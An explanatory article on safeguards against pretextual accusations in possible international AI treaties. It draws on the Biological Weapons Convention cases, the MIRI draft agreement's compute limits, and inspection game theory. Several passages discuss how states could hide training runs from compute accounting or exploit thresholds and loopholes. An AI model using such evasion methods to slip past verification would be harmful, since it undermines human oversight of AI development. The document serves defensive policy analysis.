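# Safeguards against politically motivated accusations in international AI agreements

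## Mistaken, pretextual and well-founded accusations

Members of an international agreement that limits the development of artificial intelligence (AI) will need a way to accuse one another of breaking it. A government can use that power honestly, or it can use it to embarrass a rival, gain access to the rival's laboratories or excuse its own conduct. Safeguards against politically motivated accusations are rules that discourage such abuse without silencing states that have real grounds for suspicion. They determine who may start an inspection, who judges the evidence, how sure the judge must be, how the accused state may reply and what penalty follows an abusive accusation. No AI agreement with inspections exists yet, so most of the evidence about these rules comes from arms control.

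The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, which bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons, shows what happens when an agreement lacks most of those rules. Only two states have called the formal meeting where members can air a complaint: Cuba in 1997 and Russia in 2022. Both accused the United States, and neither complaint led to an agreed answer.

### Russia's complaint of 2022

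Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and within two weeks was accusing the United States of paying for military biological research there. Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, traces this kind of accusation to Russian claims about Georgia, probably from 2008, and finds similar articles about Ukraine from 2013. Russia took the charge to the United Nations Security Council three times in spring 2022 but persuaded few members, so it turned to the convention's procedure.

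Article V of the convention obliges members to consult one another when a problem arises, and later conferences added the right to call a meeting of all members. According to Lentzos's *Biological weapon allegations*, Russia sent the United States a diplomatic note on 13 June with what it called questions. The United States replied on 23 June. Russia judged the reply insubstantial, and on 29 June it asked for the meeting, which was held behind closed doors in Geneva from 5 to 9 September.

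Russia's four main claims there concerned an American patent that it said had possible uses in biological warfare, pathogen collections in Ukrainian laboratories that it said had little to do with the diseases common in Ukraine, a Turkish drone with equipment that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol, and funding from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. In a working paper to the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting (2022), Russia said it held more than two thousand pages of documents and described the American programme as a way for Washington to approach Russia's borders unimpeded.

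The United States and Ukraine gave a different account of the same laboratories. Lederer (2022) reported that Ukraine owns and runs them, and that the American money comes from a programme that aims to make deadly outbreaks less likely and grew out of efforts in the 1990s to dismantle Soviet weapons programmes. According to Zanders, many of the papers that Russia presented as classified had been on public websites for years, including that of the US embassy in Kyiv. Both sides agreed that Ukrainian laboratories destroyed pathogens after the invasion. Russia called this a cover-up, while The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022), an earlier article by Zanders, says that the scientists were following World Health Organization advice on avoiding an accidental release.

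Ninety states attended the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting. Lentzos reviewed their statements and found that only Russia alleged a violation. Eight states supported Russia's use of the procedure and thought it had raised questions worth answering, 42 rejected the allegations, 12 backed the convention without taking a side, and 25 left no public statement. The other two were the accused states. Press reports counted 35 states for the United States and seven for Russia. Lentzos calls these counts accurate but likely to mislead, because none of the seven had endorsed the allegation itself. Despite the lopsided numbers, the meeting made no decision, because it worked by consensus and both the accuser and the accused had seats. Its *Final report* (2022) records that members reached no consensus on the outcome.

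Russia then used Article VI, which lets a member take a complaint to the Security Council and had never been invoked before. According to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022), Russia's letter of 24 October argued that the explanations given so far had not allayed its concerns. The attached draft resolution would have set up a commission of all fifteen Council members, including Russia and the United States, and required it to report by 30 November. On 2 November Russia and China voted for the draft, the United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained, so it failed.

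### Cuba's complaint of 1997

Cuba's charge concerned an American anti-narcotics plane that crossed the island with Cuban permission on 21 October 1996, on its way to Colombia. In December the authorities in Matanzas province found *Thrips palmi*, a tiny insect that ruins vegetable crops, and Cuba concluded that the plane had released it. The United States answered in February 1997 that the pilot had seen a Cuban airliner below him and had used a smoke generator to mark his position. Cuba did not accept this explanation and invoked Article V on 30 June.

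Both the flight and the infestation had possible ordinary explanations. A US spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1997) that the plane carried no spraying equipment and that its pesticide tanks held extra fuel for the long flight. An entomologist at the University of California, Davis told the paper that the insect was already widespread in the Caribbean. But the meeting in Geneva, held from 25 to 27 August, had no means of testing these claims. Its chairman, the British ambassador Ian Soutar, said in remarks archived by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) that the flight and the infestation were both real, but that the meeting could not at that stage establish a causal link between them.

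The members gave themselves more time. Under the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997), any state could submit observations, including those of its technical experts, by 27 September, and Soutar and his six vice-chairmen would try to resolve any remaining issues. Twelve states submitted observations. On 15 December, Soutar wrote to all members that the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time had made a definitive conclusion impossible.

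The Trench reports that Cuba asked for an investigation but dropped the request after the United States objected. The United States did not ask for an independent genetic analysis of the insects, which might have shown where they came from. Zanders still thinks the meeting managed the quarrel tolerably well, since both sides let the matter rest afterwards. That is a real benefit, but the meeting left open whether Cuba's accusation was true.

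### Truth and motive

People arguing about cases like these tend to confuse whether the charge is true with why the accuser made it. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022) summarises speeches after the 2022 vote that addressed both questions. On the evidence, Norway said that Russia had failed to show "probable cause" for further steps. Ghana wanted a "compelling prima facie case", meaning evidence strong enough to call for an answer, before any formal investigation. Mexico abstained because the accuser has to supply evidence and, in its view, had not. The United States and Ireland also said that the evidence was missing, but they commented on Russia's motive too. The United States spoke of dishonesty and bad faith, and Ireland said that Russia was misusing the convention to justify its invasion.

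A charge can be true or false, and a state can make it either to enforce the agreement or for some other purpose, which gives four combinations.

| | The charge is true | The charge is false |
|---|---|---|
| The accuser wants to enforce the agreement and has reasonable grounds | Well-founded accusation | Mistaken accusation |
| The accuser has another purpose | Pretextual accusation of a real violation | Pretextual accusation of an invented or imagined violation |

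An accusation is made in good faith if the accuser believes it on reasonable grounds at the time, so the top row includes honest mistakes. An accusation is pretextual if a state makes it for a purpose other than enforcement, even if it turns out to be correct. Some accusations don't fit neatly into the table. A government may want both to enforce a treaty and to hurt a rival, or it may make a sincere accusation on grounds too thin to count as reasonable.

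Most of the states that spoke in 2022 would put Russia's charge in the bottom right-hand corner. There is considerable evidence about its purpose. Russia's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council in May that only the "special military operation" could stop the activity in the laboratories, which made the charge an argument for the war. Yet Zanders, who has no doubt that the allegations were false, calls the precise motives of the wider campaign uncertain. Cuba's charge is harder to place because it is unclear from the public record whether it was an honest mistake by a country that had suffered a sudden crop loss soon after an odd-looking flight or, as the State Department called it at the time, deliberate disinformation.

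An accusation made with a bad motive can still be true. Whether a laboratory is making weapons depends on what happens there, not on why a rival accuses it. The United States said for years that the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk violated a treaty, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted it. The radar would have been a violation whatever the American reasons for raising it.

An accuser's motive does affect how much weight its unsupported word deserves. Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer puts the chance of a violation at 10 percent before any accusation. A careful state would accuse in 80 percent of cases where there is a violation and in 5 percent of cases where there is none, so its accusation raises the observer's estimate to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64 percent. A hostile state would accuse in 90 percent of cases either way, so its accusation leaves the estimate at 0.09 /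 (0.09 + 0.81), or 10 percent. The hostile state's word is therefore not evidence of either guilt or innocence. If that state also provides a satellite image or a shipping record that others can check, they can judge that material on its merits, regardless of who supplied it.

Weak evidence can also count in favour of the accused. Russia had a strong reason to look for proof and, because its forces had occupied several of the Ukrainian research facilities, unusual access to the places where proof would be. Yet the evidence it produced was largely public already. Its failure to produce more is a better reason to doubt the charge than its hostility is.

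There is also a practical reason to judge the evidence separately from the accuser's motive. Rivals have the most cause to watch each other and the best intelligence about each other, so a body that dismissed every politically motivated accusation would dismiss many true ones. A state that broke the agreement could then easily defend itself by pointing to the accuser's motive. Judging the evidence first avoids this. It also makes the decision easier for third parties. Norway, Ghana and Mexico, for example, could decline to support an investigation without having to prove what Russia intended.

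### From suspicion to consequence

An accusation here is a state's charge that another state has broken an agreement, whether made through the agreement's procedures or at a press conference. A finding is an authorised body's conclusion about that charge. Neither of the biological weapons complaints produced a finding. Dozens of governments called Russia's allegations unfounded. UN officials said they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but they also told the Security Council that the UN had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate.

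Where a treaty has fuller machinery, a case can pass through six stages.

1. Suspicion. A state notices something, often through its national technical means, which are its own monitoring tools, such as satellites and signals interception.
2. Clarification. It asks the other state to explain, privately or through the treaty's institutions.
3. Accusation. It states the charge and, if the treaty allows, asks for an inspection.
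4. Inspection. Experts examine the place in question. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another state's request; the nuclear test ban treaty calls its version an on-site inspection.
5. Finding. An authorised body says what the evidence shows.
6. Consequence. Members respond, for example with a demand for correction, a loss of rights under the treaty or sanctions.

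States do not always keep to this order. Russia accused first, in March 2022, and sent its questions in June.

A technical secretariat and an executive council usually handle the later stages of a case. The secretariat is the permanent expert staff that monitors and inspects, and the council is a smaller group of member states that makes decisions between conferences of all the members. The Chemical Weapons Convention has both. Because the Biological Weapons Convention has neither, after the Geneva meeting Russia could take its complaint only to the Security Council, where it and the United States each hold a veto. Norway objected there that Russia had drafted the resolution on its own complaint.

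Weak procedures did not protect the accused either. Zanders writes that Russia kept adding new allegations so that Ukraine and the United States could never finish answering. Lentzos points out that nothing prevents Russia from requesting more meetings and Security Council sessions.

### What exists for AI

Governments have fewer mechanisms for handling accusations about AI than about biological weapons. In late September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, and their governments agreed to continue talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The American side calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

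Much about the channel was still undecided that autumn. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Such a notification could easily become an accusation. If Washington told Beijing that a Chinese company's agent had entered an American hospital's network, Beijing would have to decide whether the message was a warning or an accusation, and the channel gives neither side a way to check the facts.

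On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, and he confirmed the plan for a direct channel for serious incidents.

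Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The AsiaOne article mentions no separate session of the dialogue, and as of December 2026 it is unclear whether the round that observers had expected in Shenzhen took place.

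None of these arrangements includes inspections or names a body that could make a finding. Only proposals go further, such as the draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would limit the computing power that developers may use to train AI models and would use inspections to check compliance, which makes it a useful test case for safeguards borrowed from arms control.

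## Why AI activity leaves room for pretextual accusations

Pretextual accusations are easiest to make where lawful and unlawful conduct look alike from outside, as they often do in AI. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), shows why. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until people can do so safely.

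The draft measures a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations a chip performs. It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP if they further train an existing model. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must approve any run above 10^22 FLOP in writing before it starts. States must also declare every cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips.

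Developers already exceed these limits. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. The United States and China would therefore enter the agreement already having the chips, staff and models needed to violate it.

Under the draft, if a developer breaks the limits without authorisation, its work also "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A state that let a run exceed the limits by only 3 percent could therefore face the most serious charge in the agreement.

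### A thousand chips for thirty days

Suppose a data centre uses 1,000 H100s for a single training run that lasts 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. Each chip can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second, so at full speed the cluster would perform about 2.56 × 10^24 operations during the run. Real clusters fall well short of this maximum, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. The share they achieve is called utilisation.

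The run comes to about 1.03 × 10^24 operations at 40 percent utilisation, which is above the limit, and about 0.90 × 10^24 at 35 percent, which is below it. The building, chips and dates are the same in both cases. The run reaches the limit at 39 percent utilisation, and at 40 percent the operator could have stayed within it by stopping about 18 hours early.

An outside observer almost certainly could not tell the two runs apart. According to Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, satellite images show the rough scale of a data centre, and other sources may give an approximate idea of its hardware, but neither shows which computations the chips perform. The observer may not even know that the site exists. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about sites with 1,000.

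Busy chips draw more power, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, conclude that there is no simple way to work out a chip's rate of computation, even from physical measurements. Power draw also depends on the type of operation, the traffic between chip and memory, and the cooling. Utilisation can be anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, and an observer would need to know it to within a few percentage points to separate the two runs in the example. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise expect that inspectors would struggle to classify a chip's work from its power consumption if a well-resourced state were trying to deceive them.

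Even if utilisation were known exactly, the total number of operations could still be disputed, because it depends on how they are counted. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. The draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the total in the format used, whichever is higher. The total also depends on whether the developer started from scratch or from an existing model.

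| The same 1,000 chips over 30 days | Operations | Result under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 40% utilisation, 16-bit, new model | 1.03 × 10^24 | Above the limit |
| 35% utilisation, 16-bit, new model | 0.90 × 10^24 | Below the limit, and lawful if inspectors approved it |
| 35% utilisation, 8-bit, new model | 1.79 × 10^24 | Above the limit |
| 35% utilisation, 16-bit, existing model | 0.90 × 10^24 | Far above the 10^23 limit for further training |

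Training programs often repeat calculations because that can be faster than retrieving stored results. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish between utilisation that counts only unique operations and utilisation that includes the repeats. The draft's definition refers to the number of operations done and does not mention repeats. The same run could therefore have a utilisation of 35 percent without repeats and 40 percent with them, and be lawful by one count but unlawful by the other.

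Under the full MIRI draft, the accused state would have a good answer to an accusation about this site. A 1,000-chip cluster is far above the 16-chip threshold, so the state would have declared it, and inspectors would have seen the code, the data and an estimate of the total before training began. An accuser would have to claim that the declaration was false or that another site existed. Under a weaker agreement without on-site inspectors, the accused state might have little evidence to offer except its own records.

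### When an honest state cannot account for its chips

Access to the site reduces the uncertainty but brings a risk of false alarms. Baker and colleagues describe compute accounting, in which inspectors check whether an operator's declared work explains all the time its chips were active. In one version, inspectors assume that the work ran efficiently, because otherwise an operator could hide a secret project by claiming that its chips were slow. Under that assumption, an honest operator whose work ran inefficiently could be wrongly suspected of hiding a project.

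Even if the operator declares the 35 percent run truthfully, inspectors would find a discrepancy if they assumed 50 percent utilisation, roughly the level that Baker and colleagues say developers commonly achieve in training. The cluster was active for 720,000 chip-hours, but at 50 percent the declared run would have needed only 504,000. The remaining 216,000 chip-hours would be enough, at 50 percent utilisation, for a secret run of about 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The operator has hidden nothing, but a hostile government could publish the discrepancy without mentioning that the run's lower utilisation explains it.

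Baker and colleagues foresee this problem. They suggest that inspectors assume a level of utilisation that operators can reach in practice and help them reach it, possibly with compensation. This help would amount to transferring technology, which they acknowledge has political drawbacks.

### Military sites, better methods and research

A cluster that could break the limit also has many lawful uses. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) points out that the same machines may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but Harack and colleagues explain that it is much harder to show that no hidden team or facility is working on one.

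Military computing makes this worse because the accused has a legitimate reason to keep inspectors out. The draft would allow more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. This concession is reasonable, but it makes those sites an obvious place for an accuser to claim a secret run is hidden. Harack and colleagues recall that Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned to attack his regime. A state can therefore refuse access for reasons other than guilt. Yet Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could treat a refusal to cooperate as a presumed violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. If an AI agreement adopted that presumption without limits, an accuser could demand access that no army would grant and then treat the refusal as proof.

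Progress in training methods also leaves room for pretextual accusations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a lawful run of 0.90 × 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that needed 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP a year earlier. A single advance can bring a larger gain, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. A rival could cite a surprisingly capable model as evidence of a hidden training run when the developer had simply found a better method.

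The draft restricts research to slow such progress, and these rules depend on judgment much more than the FLOP limits do. It restricts improvements in training methods that would "significantly increase" the capabilities of general-purpose models or "dramatically reduce" the computing they need. It permits research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, as long as the work does not advance general cognitive capabilities. But a hospital laboratory might find a way to train its diagnostic model with half the usual data. If the method also works for language models, the laboratory has arguably done restricted research unintentionally. Its government would call the work medical, a rival would call it a cover, and both could quote the agreement. The draft suggests placing American and Chinese auditors inside some projects that are "difficult to distinguish from restricted research".

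### Uncertainty as a political tool

Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, argues in an August 2026 article that governments and their domestic opponents can exploit this sort of doubt. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs and allow each other to monitor them. The two countries would have to decide how large a hidden run the monitors must be able to detect, and how quickly. Technical evidence narrows the range of sensible requirements, but politicians decide how much remaining risk to accept.

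Daley's example comes from talks on banning nuclear tests. A state can muffle the seismic signal of an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. The technique was real, though nobody knew how well it would work in practice. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and insisted that any remaining possibility of cheating ruled out a treaty. Supporters stressed how hard the technique would be to carry out. Daley expects the same dispute over AI, where some objections will expose real defects and others will be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

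Daley thinks closer monitoring can backfire. Reports on chip use may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable a country's computers are and how fast it could mobilise them in a crisis. A rival can store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. The monitored state fears this, so it restricts what it hands over. That leaves more doubt about its compliance, so the other side asks for more access, which increases the fear of spying.

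Daley writes mainly about people who want to block an agreement or demand more in return for supporting it, but his argument also applies to pretextual accusations, which he does not discuss as such. An accuser can choose the assumptions least favourable to its rival, as opponents of the test ban did, and demand the access that its rival most fears to give. The accuser then gets either useful information if the rival agrees or a new grievance if it refuses.

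As a partial remedy, Daley wants monitoring systems that separate information about whether a state is complying from everything else they could reveal, and that let the inspected state check what they collected and kept. He concedes that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state. He also wants the parties to agree in advance which methods of cheating to test, and to have others repeat the tests. A government that later raised the possibility of an unusual method would have to explain why the tests did not rule it out.

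### Charges already in circulation

American and Chinese officials and companies already accuse each other of wrongdoing over AI. One accusation concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models in breach of its terms of use. DeepSeek's researchers later said they had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages they collected contained some text written by AI.

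Other accusations concern chips. Baker and colleagues report that the United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries. American officials say that Chinese buyers get around the rules by smuggling, and one official accused DeepSeek of trying to use shell companies in South-East Asia. Nvidia answered that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. China's government says that the United States stretches the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies. It has also voiced suspicion that Nvidia's H20 chips contain hidden means of remote access, which Nvidia denies.

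These accusations concern a company's terms of use, American export law and Chinese security rules, not a treaty. But the same conduct could lead to treaty accusations later. The draft counts only processes that adjust a model's parameters, so the computing used to produce text for a new model with an older one would apparently not count towards the new model's total. A distilled model could therefore look too capable for its declared training run, and a rival could cite the mismatch as evidence of cheating. Smuggled chips would raise suspicions of hidden clusters, which Scher and colleagues expect in any case. They write that each of the two powers will assume the other is hiding chips.

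### Rules that leave less to argue about

Clearer definitions would remove some of these openings. The draft leaves much of the detail to annexes, including a precise definition of an AI chip. The thousand-chip example suggests what an annex on counting would have to settle:

- whether repeated operations count
- when a run begins and ends
- how to add up work that developers split between sites
- how much utilisation inspectors assume when the operator's records are incomplete
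- how large an error the inspectors' estimate may contain

Estimation error matters most near the limit. If estimates can be wrong by 15 percent, an estimate of 1.03 × 10^24 should not be enough on its own to support an accusation. Operators could also declare how they will count before a run starts, so that any dispute about the method comes up while they can still change the plan.

Scher and colleagues argue that numerical limits prevent disputes over the meaning of words, and they cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. But the cap still left room for disputes over how large the explosions had been. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the cap, based on seismic estimates whose accuracy American scientists disputed.

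No numerical limit can separate permitted research from restricted research, so a state could ask for a ruling in advance on whether the restrictions cover a project. Under the draft, the Research Controls division of the technical body would answer such questions from researchers, organisations and governments. The hospital laboratory could describe its method and get a ruling before publishing. If a rival later accused the laboratory, its government could produce the ruling. The ruling should protect only work that matches the description, because otherwise a cheat could get approval for one project and carry out another.

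Advance rulings have two drawbacks. Applicants must reveal their plans, perhaps to a competitor, and a government could obstruct its rival by refusing permission, without having to accuse it of anything. Under the draft, the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, and inspectors from either country can withhold approval for a training run above 10^22 FLOP.

Safe harbours avoid that problem by treating conduct as lawful if it meets stated conditions, without a separate decision each time. The draft has several. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, and a group of chips with no more capacity than 16 H100s may stay outside declared facilities. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The technical body could also exempt activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology,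 in some cases even above 10^24. These rules spare small users from accusations, but a cheat might connect many small clusters for one large run, so the draft forbids operators to network exempt chips into a larger cluster or to split a cluster up to escape monitoring.

All these definitions would need regular revision. If the computing needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, the 10^24 limit would have to drop to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two to hold capability steady. The draft's research restrictions are meant to slow that decline, but it would probably continue to some extent.

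A government could create grounds to accuse a rival by pushing for a lower threshold while the rival is halfway through a large training run. The draft lets the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately when delay would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. A fair rule would apply a lower threshold only to new runs. If a run already under way became dangerous, the technical body could order a pause without treating the state as a violator.

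### The case against precise rules

A cheat can also learn from precise rules exactly what to avoid. Scher and colleagues worry that an agreement covering only machine learning would encourage researchers to develop other kinds of AI that fall outside the definition. They therefore choose a broad definition, which they admit may be too broad because it might cover spellcheckers. A fixed FLOP limit has a similar weakness. Daley notes that some models gain new abilities when they use more computing on each answer, without a new training run.

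An agreement could deal with this by attaching different consequences to precise and general rules. Only a breach of a precise rule would support a finding of violation. Conduct that complied with the precise rules but seemed to defeat their purpose would lead to consultations and, if the concern proved sound, to a new rule. This would protect a state that followed the rules as written, but a state that found a way around them would escape blame until a new rule covered its conduct.

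How much that matters depends on the agreement's purpose. If it is meant to warn each side of the other's progress, as in Daley's example, a loophole that stays open for a few months may be tolerable. Scher and colleagues would find it much harder to accept, because they believe that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. Emergency pauses could narrow this difference. Scher and colleagues' draft already lets the technical body halt a monitored run that shows worrying capabilities, without first deciding whether the state broke a rule.

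## What game theory says about false alarms and the incentive to accuse

Inspectors who check whether a training run stayed below 10^24 FLOP can miss a real violation or report one that never happened. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show how many of these errors can occur before states no longer find it worthwhile to comply with an agreement. It can also show when a state would gain from making an accusation it knows is false, though researchers seem to have studied that question much less.

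### Inspection games

In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources wants another player, usually called the inspectee, to obey a rule that the inspectee may gain by breaking. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) dates the first serious work on these games to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of arms control inspections.

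*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) asks how an inspector should spread a few inspections over a larger number of occasions, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. As *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes the game, the inspectee can count the inspector's visits and breaks the rule at most once. In each period, neither side knows the other's choice when making its own. An inspection that coincides with a violation always catches it.

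Suppose an inspector may visit a data centre once in three months, and a state that cheats loses as much if caught as it gains if not. The inspector should choose the month at random, according to von Stengel's formula, with a 25 percent chance of each of the first two months and a 50 percent chance of the last. The last month gets more weight because the state can cheat safely once it has seen the visit. The state can still expect half the gain of an undetected violation. Von Stengel also shows that this plan remains the best one if the state can cheat several times, provided the penalty is proportional to the gain. The inspector therefore doesn't need to know whether the state has already cheated.

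Dresher's game is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains the other loses. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, dropped that assumption. Both sides usually prefer compliance to a violation that the inspector catches, since the state suffers a penalty and the inspector has failed to prevent the violation. Maschler also let the inspector announce the probabilities of inspection in advance, though not the dates. The state has already promised to comply, so it cannot openly threaten to break its word. Von Stengel finds that committing to the announced probabilities helps the inspector, because the state then complies for as long as inspections remain.

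The inspector in Dresher's game never accuses an innocent state, but later work added that possibility. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) survey four decades of research and treat inspection as a statistical problem in which the inspector must judge from data whether the state behaved legally. Avenhaus and colleagues point out that, unlike in ordinary statistics, a state with something to hide may have manipulated the data.

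### Why a more sensitive alarm catches more innocent states

A hypothetical example shows how false alarms and missed violations are related. Suppose honest operators leave an average of 10 percent of their chip-hours unexplained, and operators with a secret training run leave an average of 20 percent. In each group, the unexplained share follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Inspectors have to decide how large an unexplained share counts as a violation.

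| Inspectors report a violation above | False alarms among honest states | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% unexplained | 31% | 7% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 17.5% | 7% | 31% |
| 20% | 2% | 50% |
| 22.5% | 0.6% | 69% |

A lower threshold for raising an alarm catches more cheats, but also flags more honest operators whose records are poor or whose chips ran inefficiently. Avenhaus notes that an inspector who must catch every violation has to raise the alarm about everyone, and that ruling out false alarms entirely means missing every violation.

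Better evidence can reduce both errors. If the standard deviation fell to 2.5 points, a threshold of 15 percent would give a rate of about 2 percent for each. That strengthens the case for helping operators reach a known level of utilisation and keep comparable records.

False alarms also accumulate. If each inspection has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a state inspected every month has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) therefore uses the overall chance of error across a series of inspections when timing does not matter to the players. In one of Avenhaus's models, each false alarm leaves both the inspector and the state worse off, so extra inspections can do net harm if the state would have complied without them.

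### When compliance pays

Let *a* be the probability of a false alarm when a state complies, and *m* the probability that inspectors miss a violation. An undetected violation gains the state 1, a detected one costs it *b*, and a false finding costs it *f*. A state that complies and avoids a false finding gets 0. Its average results are therefore:

- if it complies: −*fa*
- if it violates: *m* − *b*(1 − *m*)

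Compliance pays if the first figure is at least as large as the second, which means that

*b*(1 − *m*) − *m* ≥ *fa*.

Avenhaus derives the same condition with a separate symbol for the gain from cheating. If a false finding costs as much as a true one, then *f* = *b*, and dividing by *b* gives

(1 − *m*) − *a* ≥ *m*/*b*.

The left side is the probability of detecting a real violation minus the probability of a false alarm. If inspectors are as likely to condemn a state that complies as one that cheats, the difference is zero and the state has no reason to comply, however severe the penalty.

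With *b* = 4 and *m* = 0.3, the condition becomes 0.7 − *a* ≥ 0.075, so *a* can be at most 0.625. This limit is very lenient, because a state would still do better by complying than by cheating even if inspectors wrongly condemned it in six out of ten inspections when it was honest.

But no state would accept such an agreement. At the limit, an honest member would lose an average of 2.5 per inspection. If membership were worth only 1 to it over the same period, it would leave unless *a* were below 0.25. Other states would also learn almost nothing from the findings. If 5 percent of inspected states were cheating, a finding of violation would raise the probability of guilt to only 5.6 percent with *a* = 0.625. With *a* = 0.05, the probability would rise to 42 percent, so the accused state would still probably be innocent.

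A cautious alarm can also deter cheating. The strictest threshold in the table above misses 69 percent of violations but has a false-alarm rate of only 0.6 percent. With *b* = *f* = 4, a state would still lose about 0.54 on average by cheating, compared with about 0.02 by complying. However, most states that cheat anyway will go undetected.

The result also depends on how much damage a false finding does. Avenhaus assumes that a false alarm harms the state less than a detected violation, which is plausible if inspectors clear the matter up quickly. If *f* were 0.5 in the example, even constant false alarms would not make cheating worthwhile. But a false finding might both lead to sanctions and expose military secrets. If *f* were 10, *a* could not exceed 0.25 without making cheating worthwhile.

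An agreement can deter violations with frequent inspections and mild penalties, or with rare inspections and severe ones. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) examines this choice for a firm that audits its applicants and sometimes flags honest ones. A firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations audits little and penalises severely, while a planner who counts that harm audits more and penalises less. Powerful states drafting an AI agreement might also prefer rare inspections and severe penalties if they expected false findings to fall mainly on others.

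False alarms also make inspectors less willing to inspect. In Avenhaus's model, an inspector who expects a state to comply would rather not inspect, because any alarm would be false. The state knows this and sometimes cheats. Suppose that catching a violation is worth five times as much to the inspector as avoiding a false alarm, and that inspections catch 70 percent of violations. The state would then cheat about 3 percent of the time if the false-alarm rate were 10 percent, and 12.5 percent of the time if it were 50 percent.

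Avenhaus's remedy is for the inspector to verify every time and to credibly announce the false-alarm rate in advance, setting it just high enough that cheating is no longer worthwhile. For an AI agreement, this would mean publishing, before inspections begin, how large a discrepancy must be to support a finding of cheating. Inspectors could not then lower the threshold for a country they disliked, but a country planning to cheat would also learn how much it could hide.

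### Deterring a secret AI project

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) applies similar reasoning to two rival powers that agree to pause AI development when one is six months ahead. In its main example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, an open race is worth 1.0, and a secret advance is worth 3.2 to the country that makes it if the rival does not respond. If the rival learns of the advance in time, it restarts its own programme and the race resumes.

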